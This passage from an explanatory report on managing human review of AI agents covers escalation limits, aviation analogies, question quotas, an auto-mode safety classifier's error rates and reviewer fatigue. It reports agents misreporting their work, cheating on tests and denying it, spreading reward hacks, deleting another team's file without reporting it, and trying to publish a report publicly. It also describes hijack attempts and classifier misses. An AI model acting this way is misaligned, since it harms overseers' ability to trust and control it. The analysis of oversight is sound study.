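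*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing a limit on escalations into the legal document that authorises an agent. Software would check each of the agent's actions against the document's clauses, then allow it, refuse it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person. If escalations exceeded the document's acceptable rate, the software would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver.

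Narrowing the agent's authority reduces the load on people if more actions are refused, but increases it if more actions need approval. Requiring a second approver adds to the load during a flood of requests, since 40 escalations would need 80 reviews. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that narrowing the agent's authority could cause a company to break a contract, so the document has to limit how far that authority can be narrowed.

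Blycha and colleagues also expect the software to learn from past decisions. When the responsible person consistently approves one kind of action, the software could propose allowing it in future, and the person would have to agree only once. But if the person had given the earlier approvals without thinking, the company could end up permanently allowing actions that nobody had properly considered. Blycha and colleagues concede that their design can't ensure that people judge carefully. They have not tested it, but they plan to run simulations.

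### How air traffic control limits demand

Air traffic controllers face a similar problem, and their employers monitor demand rather than expect them to work faster. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, sets a demand threshold for each sector, the block of airspace that a controller or small team handles. The traffic system issues an alert for any 15-minute interval in which it predicts demand above that threshold (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*).

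The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* explains that the number comes from a model of controllers' workload. Staff can change it during the day, for instance because of storms or broken equipment. Traffic managers and representatives of the area concerned must agree on any change to the baseline and record their reasons. The system must forecast traffic at least an hour ahead, and preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so that staff have time to act before the aircraft arrive.

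The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes one remedy, the ground delay programme. Managers give each flight an arrival slot and subtract the flying time to work out when it should leave. A two-hour flight with a slot at 2 p.m. stays on the ground until noon, even if it was ready at 11. A ground stop, which keeps all affected flights from leaving, is among the most restrictive measures, so managers must consider alternatives before using it.

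The equivalent for agents would be to reserve a reviewer before starting a job. If Tom's next free slot is at 11:30 and the job takes an agent 45 minutes, the agent should start at 10:45. If it started at 10:00, the finished code would wait 45 minutes for review, and other developers might change the files it depends on in that time. An agent that hasn't started also leaves no half-finished changes behind.

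SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, an aviation safety reference entry, lists flights that should be exempt from such delays, including emergencies, medical flights and search and rescue. These flights get priority because of their purpose, not because an airline says they are urgent. The entry also advises restricting only the traffic that causes the problem, and only for as long as demand exceeds capacity.

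In November 2025 the FAA ordered airlines to reduce domestic flights at 40 busy airports, with cuts due to reach 10%, because air traffic controllers had become less able to handle the traffic. They had worked without pay since government funding lapsed in early October, and the FAA (2025) said staffing shortages were "driving fatigue" and increasing risk. Staffing recovered before the cuts reached 10%, and according to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025), it lowered the required cut to 6%, then 3%, and ended it on 17 November. A company could likewise run fewer agents when two of its five reviewers are ill.

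Limits based on forecasts fail when the forecasts are wrong. France's civil aviation authority, DGAC (2018), found that some airspace sectors received at least 10% more traffic than their declared capacity because flights departed late or didn't follow their planned heights or routes. Agents are harder to predict than aircraft, because a job expected to take 45 minutes may take three hours and there is no equivalent of a flight plan for the questions an agent will ask.

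Limits on flights are also expensive. In one week of severe weather in June 2026, they delayed 22% of flights in Europe, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026). But for a week in March, EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview* (2026) attributes 79% of en-route restriction delays to controller capacity or staffing. AVweb's *European Air Traffic Delays Rise, Cost Billions* reports an estimate by IATA, the airlines' association, that delays related to air navigation cost €16.1 billion between 2015 and October 2025. IATA attributes 71% of this to shortages of capacity or staff. Airlines have an interest in blaming the controllers' employers, but the figures still show how a temporary measure can become a substitute for hiring.

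The FAA's rules address this danger by requiring a sector's managers to look for a lasting solution, such as redrawing the sector, if it is overloaded at the same time every day. If they can't fix the problem themselves, a regional office has 60 days from receiving their report to send a draft action plan to the national command centre. A company that delays agents' requests every morning could follow the same procedure, using its record of delays as evidence that it needs more reviewers or fewer agents.

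### When to interrupt

Even a manageable number of requests can do harm if they arrive at bad moments. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a Microsoft paper first presented in 1999, proposed that software should notify someone only when doing so is worth more than the interruption costs:

net value of an alert = value of telling the person now − cost of interrupting

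The value of telling someone about a request immediately depends on how long they would otherwise take to look. Suppose there is a 10% chance that delaying a request costs £2 a minute and a 90% chance that it costs 1p a minute. The expected cost is 0.1 × £2 + 0.9 × £0.01, or about 21p a minute. If Ines would otherwise check her requests in half an hour, telling her immediately saves about £6.27 on average.

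The cost of interrupting her depends on what she is doing, which the software can only estimate. Suppose an interruption costs £8 if she is concentrating and £1 if she is catching up on messages. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the expected cost is £5.20, and interrupting her has a net benefit of £1.07. If she would check within 20 minutes anyway, the benefit before subtracting the cost drops to £4.18, so the software should wait.

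The same calculation can justify grouping requests. Three messages worth £2 each aren't worth sending separately if each interruption costs £5.20. Together they are worth £6, so a combined alert is worth sending even if it takes a little longer to read and costs £5.50. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit, because messages that arrive close together often concern the same matter.

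To estimate whether someone was busy, they used calendars, office sounds, the programs in use, and keyboard and mouse activity. Employees might reasonably object to such surveillance. The calculation includes the harm to Ines's own work, but for an approval gate it also needs to include the chance that she will approve a dangerous action because her mind is still on her code. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) similarly separates the value of information from the value of an alert, since even useful information can distract someone from a more important task.

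A simpler approach is to wait for a natural break. In an experiment with 50 people, published in 2006, Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan compared interruptions in the middle of a task with the same interruptions between tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer to finish their main tasks, made twice as many errors and were 31% to 106% more annoyed. Software could hold routine requests to Ines until she saves her changes or starts a test. But she might work for two hours without a break, so the hold also needs a time limit.

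Batching collects messages and delivers them at set times. In a 2015 study by Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn, 124 adults reported less stress during a week when they limited themselves to checking email three times a day than during a week when they checked it as often as they liked. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) divided 237 smartphone users into groups that received notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all. After two weeks, people who received them three times a day reported better moods and felt more attentive and productive. Hourly batches made little difference, and people who received no notifications felt more anxious.

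Both experiments relied mainly on self-reports, and neither measured how well people made decisions. They also involved messages that could usually wait, whereas an agent that works for half an hour and then stops would complete only half an hour's work between batches three hours apart. Osmani recommends reviewing several agents' work in one sitting because returning to each separately means recalling what it was doing. But small batches are safer, because a reviewer with 40 approvals in a batch could be approving by reflex before the end.

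### Why senders ask too much

It cost almost nothing for the sales manager's agent to send Ruth eleven questions, but answering them required £220 worth of her time. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The sales department doesn't pay for Ruth's time, so it has little reason to use less of it. If every department does the same, each one's questions delay the others'.

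One remedy is to charge senders. If the sales department paid £20 per question, the manager might still send the question about Friday but check whether the others were needed before sending them. In 2004 Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a variant for unwanted email, in which the sender puts down a deposit that the recipient can keep. Ruth could return the deposit for the Friday question and keep the deposits for the others.

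A charge for requests affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent's software takes it into account, or if the person who started the agent pays it and changes the agent's instructions. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, agents factored in such a price when deciding whether to ask. In a real organisation, prices could give the richest department the most legal advice and discourage people from reporting problems.

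A quota gives each sender a fixed amount of attention instead. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested quotas with eight AI models acting as agents in customer service and shopping tasks. Simulated customers began with a vague request and revealed their preferences only when asked. The researchers charged more for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking:

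cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability / 20) + (1 − value / 10)

If an agent asks a customer to confirm their only order, an AI judge might give the question 18 out of 20 for readability and 2 out of 10 for value. The question's burden is then 1.9, made up of 1 for asking it, 0.1 for the lost readability points and 0.8 for the lost value points. Asking whether the customer would accept a particular replacement might score 18 and 9, for a burden of 1.2. Two people compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher total burden more tiring 75% of the time.

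| Questions allowed per task | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The total score overstates how well quotas work, because agents that asked nothing already scored fairly well. Agents allowed only one question lost half the benefit of asking. But an enforced limit reduced the burden on people much more than telling agents to ask sparingly, which reduced it by only 16%.

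When agents checked each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers, the cost fell by another 13%. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions and only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike. In the shopping tasks, it sometimes blocked a necessary question because it wrongly treated the options on a product page as the customer's preferences.

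The differences between models were larger still. On telecom tasks without a quota, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and scored 31.9 points higher than when it couldn't ask. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points. A company may therefore save more attention by choosing a different model than by tightening the quota. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a similar result for review. Two systems were almost equally accurate when working alone, but to reach the required reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and only 29.6% of the other's.

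These tests used real agents but simulated people, who never tired or answered in a hurry. The quotas also exempted confirmations that the rules required, so the results don't apply to approval gates. The other mechanisms have less support. The reviewer budget and the governed escalation rate are proposals, and the evidence for matching the number of agents to the review rate is Osmani's experience. The experiments on natural breaks and batching involved people but no AI agents. Rate limits, backpressure, priority lanes and time-outs are routinely used in computing to protect machines, but there is little evidence on whether they keep human reviewers attentive.

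### What limits cost

The most visible drawback of limiting requests is delay, which a company can measure and often tolerate, since an idle agent costs little. Guessing is harder to detect. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent that had used up its quota carried on without the answer. If an agent at Tolland Pumps guesses which of two customers called Patel should receive an invoice, nobody may notice until the wrongly billed customer complains.

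Fewer questions are not always better. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit on questions obtained only 31% of the requirements that customers had not mentioned at the start. Agents can also get around a quota on messages by putting five questions into one message, which saves the reviewer little reading.

A limit could also block a warning. For example, an agent might ask its three questions for the day and then discover that the web shop is showing customers' addresses to strangers. Warnings need to be exempt from the limit, but agents may then label ordinary questions as warnings, just as the sales agent labelled everything urgent. The company can at least record the requests it held back and have someone read a sample. If the sample contains important requests, the limit is too strict.

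When a request doesn't get through, the agent's next step should depend on the type of request. If the agent wanted to ask a question, it may be able to choose an option that is easy to undo and record that it guessed. If it needed approval, it must not act, because otherwise the limit on requests would remove the approval gate whenever reviewers were busiest.

Reviewers who receive fewer requests have more time for each, but they may not use it well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed faults that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the faults.

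## Can other AI systems take over part of the reviewing?

Rate limits and backpressure change when a request reaches someone, but a person still has to answer it. A company can also have a second AI system answer agents' requests or check their work, so that only some of the requests and work reach people. This approach is most advanced in programming, where the best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code.

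### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier allows or blocks actions that the user would otherwise be asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview in March, and in August Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

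The agent can read and search files without the classifier's approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder without approval, because programmers can undo those edits. The classifier judges nearly everything else, such as commands and downloads. It starts with a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reviews it again, reasoning step by step.

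The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. It checks what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion.

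When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

Auto mode might have saved the drawings at Tolland Pumps. If Ines's agent had written the clean-up script itself, the classifier would have judged the deletion inside it rather than its harmless-sounding name. But if the script was already in the company's files, the classifier wouldn't have received its contents and could have made the same mistake as Ines.

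### Errors in 10,000 actions

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of a separate set of dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. If D is the number of dangerous actions in every 10,000, then:

harmless actions blocked = 0.004 × (10,000 − D)

dangerous actions missed = 0.17 × D

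Anthropic doesn't give a value for D, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 17 |

The last row matches Tolland Pumps, where one action in a hundred is harmful. For every 10,000 actions, the company's own detector would send reviewers 1,080 alerts, 90 of them for harmful actions. The classifier would block about 123 actions, 83 of them harmful. It would miss seven more harmful actions than the detector but raise about 40 false alarms instead of 990.

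Anthropic chose to let more dangerous actions through in exchange for blocking far fewer harmless ones. The quick check alone would miss only about 7 of the 100 dangerous actions, but it would block about 840 harmless ones. The second check removes about 800 of those wrong blocks and lets about ten more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

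The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those 52 are actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. Anthropic has since strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, a British safety company, and the share of Apollo's test attacks that got past it fell from 12% to 7%.

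### Compared with people

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers who worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic published enough figures to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

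| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore also harder for people to spot, so adding a person who clicks through prompts would catch few of them.

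The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan had to assume a decline like this in his simulated reviewers, and these results are evidence that it happens in real people. Fatigue may not account for the whole decline, since testers who click fastest also get through the most prompts. But even early on, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only a small part of their failure.

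The testers had no stake in the code, and a developer protecting their own company's data might look harder. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The study compares auto mode with typical clicking rather than careful reading. Anthropic's engineers concede that someone who already checks every action carefully arguably loses protection by switching to auto mode, and the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

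Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. Auto mode would also show a lower percentage if the software flagged more trivial incidents there, even if the number of serious incidents were the same.

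### Automated code review and summaries

AI systems can also check finished work before a person does. Osmani (2026) reports in *Agentic Code Review* that Anthropic's automated reviewer raised the share of the company's pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong, but they may not have marked every wrong one, and the figure excludes faults that the automated reviewer missed.

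Other AI review tools vary widely in accuracy. In one benchmark, Greptile caught about 82% of bugs and CodeRabbit caught 44%, though Greptile raised more false alarms. In another benchmark, CodeRabbit had the best overall score, but only about half of its comments were correct.

An engineer ran four such tools on 146 real pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, but at 93.4% of those places only one tool raised a finding. Osmani concludes that teams with a lot at stake should run two tools that work differently. More tools may catch more faults, but they also add to the review load. The four tools produced 679 findings, or between four and five per pull request. If each finding takes two minutes to assess, the reviewer spends about nine minutes per pull request on them, which is nearly as long as GitHub's whole review routine.

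None of these figures measures how much time automated review saves people. Osmani cites newer Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which median review time rose by 441.5% and merges without any review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high AI use. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they can't show whether automated reviewers help, but they show that such tools haven't stopped the queues from growing.

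AI may save reviewers time by helping them decide what to read closely. Osmani has an AI model sort incoming pull requests into those that look safe, those that need work and those that carry high risk. He then spends a few minutes confirming the safe ones and reads the risky ones carefully. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), Google's Lee Boonstra describes a related method in which each of the team's pull requests comes with an AI-written guide to what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. Boonstra gives no figures for faults caught or time saved.

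Such a guide saves time only if the reviewer reads less of the work. Suppose Tom needs 40 minutes to check ten files. A guide takes him three minutes to read and lists four of them for him to check, which takes 16 minutes. He saves 21 minutes but can't find faults in the six files he skips. The guide is therefore also an escalation rule, and a company should test how often it leaves out something important.

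### Approving a plan, a step or a batch

A company can also reduce the number of requests by choosing what people approve. Suppose an agent's job takes 100 steps. The times in the table are illustrative.

| What the person approves | Time needed | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 50 minutes, at 30 seconds each | A dangerous step among many harmless ones |
| The plan | 5 minutes | Anything the agent does differently later |
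| The finished batch | 10 minutes | Harm that happened along the way |

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan simply to ask for a different design, so this doesn't prove that they are better at spotting danger in plans. But correcting a plan wastes little effort, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet.

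Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who relies almost entirely on detailed written plans to run 20 to 30 agents. Chen submits about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. An automated check examines the code before it is merged. But Chen works alone, so he doesn't have to share an understanding of the code with a team or maintain a ten-year-old system.

A plan can't cover what an agent does when something goes wrong. When an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The plan would presumably have mentioned only the internal drive. The classifier checks individual steps, so it stopped the agent.

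Batch review comes too late to stop irreversible actions. Boonstra once asked an agent working in auto-approve mode to create a button. The agent also clicked it, triggering an old email agent that sent false messages to fifty colleagues. Batches also tend to grow too big to read. One of Boonstra's pull requests was so large that no single reviewer could understand it, and splitting it up produced a chain of smaller ones that each had to wait for another.

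A team can combine the three kinds of approval. If Tom spends five minutes on the plan and ten on the result, and a classifier checks the steps, the job takes 15 minutes of his time instead of 50. Some steps, such as deleting drawings or emailing customers, still need his approval.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If two systems each miss 20% of faults independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they always miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%. Two models from the same company are likely to fall in between, because they share much of their training. Osmani warns that when one agent writes code, another reviews it and a third judges the result, all three may confidently agree on the same error. Checking for disagreement between the tools won't reveal such an error, because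 none of them flags it.

Models may also favour their own work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A company that lets the same model write a report and choose the final version could therefore end up with a worse report.

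Earlier studies found that models rate their own writing and judgements more highly than those of other models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) notes that real differences in quality may explain part of this. That explanation doesn't fit Epoch's result, since the human work was better. It also doesn't fit the experiments in *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, where models often rated an action as less risky when they had just taken it than when they judged the same action afresh.

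*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (Feng, 2025) found that disguising who produced the work can make AI judges more accurate, though not every disguise works. Stronger models were better judges overall, but they overestimated their own accuracy and did especially badly at judging cases they had got wrong themselves. A company should therefore start the review in a fresh session, preferably with a model from another developer, and leave out the first agent's account of its work.

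Catching a fault may also not stop it from spreading when agents share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 34% of agents cheated on a task after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The rejected solution was still in the team's shared record, where they could copy it. An AI reviewer should therefore remove rejected work from the shared record.

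### What a summary can leave out

With a clear summary and passing tests, Tom would have depended on the agent to report anything that had gone wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

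An agent can also report a problem but misunderstand it. In an earlier round of Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the other models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The summary would have misled a reader, but checking the settings would have revealed the mistake.

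Asking the agent whether it did the work properly is not a reliable check. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

How much an agent's work needs checking depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest in the test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

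At those rates, the best model would cheat on 8 of 1,000 similar jobs and the worst on 628. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to test for cheating, so a company's own rate could be quite different. But the gap between models is so large that, as with agents' questions, changing the model may help more than changing the review rules.

### Will people still need to review?

Some developers expect better models to make most human review unnecessary. Cat Wu of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that for threats such as data theft the risks in auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer". An outside company tried 720 times to hijack Claude agents in auto mode through hidden instructions, and every attempt failed. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even without auto mode, so the agents themselves had become hard to hijack.

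Better models also let people stop checking whole kinds of work. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. Until then, someone has to find and fix the shortfalls in an output that meets 65% of the standard.

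To justify removing people from reviewing, supporters would have to show that AI reviewers catch more serious errors than careful people with enough time. Anthropic's experiment showed only that the classifier beats people who click through prompts. Supporters would also need evidence from outside the companies that sell the tools, and it would have to cover work that software can't easily test, such as legal work or, as Reid and colleagues add, long-term planning.

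The opposing view is that people will still be needed as models improve, because agents will take more actions. A classifier that misses 17% of harmful actions would let through an average of 1.7 of the ten at Tolland Pumps each day. If the agents became ten times safer but the company ran twenty times as many actions, there would be 20 harmful actions a day and the classifier would miss 3.4 of them.

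A few of these could do serious harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and classes 121 of them as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the counts don't measure how often such harm occurs. Osmani says that a model reviews the code it is given and rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down.

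But people may not catch the mistakes that software makes. Anthropic's testers rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Supporters of human review would have to show that reviewers with more time and fewer requests do much better on the cases the software gets wrong, and that they keep that skill when they see few such cases.

The evidence is good enough for Tolland Pumps to let a classifier decide on the routine commands that Ines was approving by reflex, provided the company can undo them. There is no comparable evidence for Ruth's liability clauses or for deleting the only copy of a customer's drawings, so a person should still decide on those.

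## How should reviewers' jobs be arranged, and who is responsible for their workload?

If Tolland Pumps lets software decide on routine commands, its staff will make fewer decisions, but those left will be the difficult ones. The staff will also see fewer of the ordinary cases that taught them the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft.

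### Hard decisions, little practice

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, which Bainbridge called "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these is taking over when the automatic system fails. Something unusual has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than normal. But someone who has spent months only watching the system is out of practice, and correcting their own clumsy adjustments adds to their work.

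People who stop doing a task lose knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge feared that the people monitoring automated plants in her day relied on skills from their years of manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Ruth learned to judge liability clauses by drafting and negotiating them. A lawyer who joins Tolland Pumps next year and only checks agents' questions about contracts may not learn to judge them.

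Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in suddenly must decide with minimal information, as Tom does when an agent that has worked alone for half an hour sends him a question.

She thought checking a computer's decisions could even be impossible. If a company installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the person can't follow its reasoning and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This applies more to Tom's 2,000 lines of code than to Ines's clean-up script, because Ines doesn't need to be a better programmer than the agent to know that the company wants to keep its customers' drawings.

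Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Where stopping the process was simple and cheap, she preferred an automatic shutdown to a hurried human rescue. Stopping an agent is usually inexpensive, so companies can often do the same. She also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea that a solution can make the problem worse, applying it to training, procedures and design. For example, a checklist for every approval would add to the workload that made reviewers careless.

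### Does overseeing agents weaken the overseer?

In their August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more than a person can follow, so people take shortcuts. Developers assume, for instance, that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes the tests. Each time people take a shortcut, they miss a chance to look for evidence and form their own view. As they lose practice at this, they rely on shortcuts even more.

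They add that the damage could spread to the agents, because developers often train and evaluate models using people's ratings and approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could produce models that write more text like that, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. Salerno and colleagues' survey confirms that people skim and approve by default. The evidence that this weakens their ability comes largely from studies of other tools. One found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but that doesn't show that they would later overlook a dangerous command. The effect on training is a hypothesis.

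It is a position paper, so it argues for a view without testing it in an experiment. It proposes six groups of remedies, shown here with invented examples from Tolland Pumps.

| Group | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Making people think before they approve | Ruth writes down how risky a clause is before she sees the agent's view |
| Decision design | Choosing what needs a person's approval, and when | Tom reviews a complete feature instead of thirty separate steps |
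| Behavioural monitoring | Measuring whether people still review properly | Software notices that Ines approves long scripts within seconds |
| Training and exercises | Maintaining expertise and healthy doubt | Farid matches payments by hand one morning a month |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Tom and a colleague take turns at reviewing |
| Role design | Giving the job to someone competent who has reason to do it well | Finance, not sales, approves discounts that the sales agent proposes |

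Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners, which may be a useful adaptation. But a third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they had become less careful, so a company can't assume that experience will help.

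Others expect better tools and explanations to be enough. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that using an explanation takes judgement, that the explanation can be wrong, and that no interface makes up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. Their argument is convincing about expertise but less so about fatigue, because auto mode lets Claude work nine times as long between interruptions without any change to people's jobs.

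Finally, better-aligned agents might make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules require oversight, and that ratings from inattentive people are a poor basis for training agents. The rules are why companies need reviewers today, but they aren't evidence that reviewers achieve anything. The reply also barely covers better automatic checkers, although Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did. Better working conditions might narrow that gap, but Mitchell and colleagues propose improvements without testing them. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

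### Breaks and rotation

Bainbridge, citing experiments by Norman Mackworth, claimed that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial and had to report its occasional double jumps. Monitoring agents that act without asking for approval is similar work. Ines had too many events to handle rather than too few, with a request every 45 seconds.

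A well-known study of judges offers only weak evidence that breaks also help people who make one decision after another. Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a food break. But critics pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random, since prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last, so fatigue may not explain the fall.

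Anthropic's experiment suggests roughly how much breaks could help at an approval gate. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 13.6% overall. If breaks had kept everyone as alert as at the start, the testers would have rejected about 170 of every 1,000 dangerous commands instead of 136. Breaks take little time, so the improvement would be worth having, but the testers would still have approved about 830.

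Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without. It can relieve boredom and keep several people familiar with the work, but whoever takes over has to catch up. Suppose Tom and a colleague each need ten minutes to find out what the agents are doing. Catching up takes a third of their reviewing time if they swap every half hour, but only about 8% if they swap every two hours. Frequent rotation therefore suits unrelated requests better than a long project.

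### Reviewers who gain nothing from approving

Ines wants her agents to finish her feature, so she gains from every approval. Mitchell and colleagues would give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from it. The best evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran with factories in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit.

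For half the factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the separation contributed. The old auditors also had a reason to cheat, whereas Ines was only in a hurry. But the result makes it plausible that people check more honestly when the people they're checking can't reward them for a favourable answer.

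An independent reviewer knows less about the work, and reviewing it adds to someone else's workload. Independence also isn't enough by itself to ensure a careful review, since Tom had not written the code he approved and still read only three of the 31 files. Tolland Pumps could reserve independent review for actions it can't undo and leave Ines to approve the rest.

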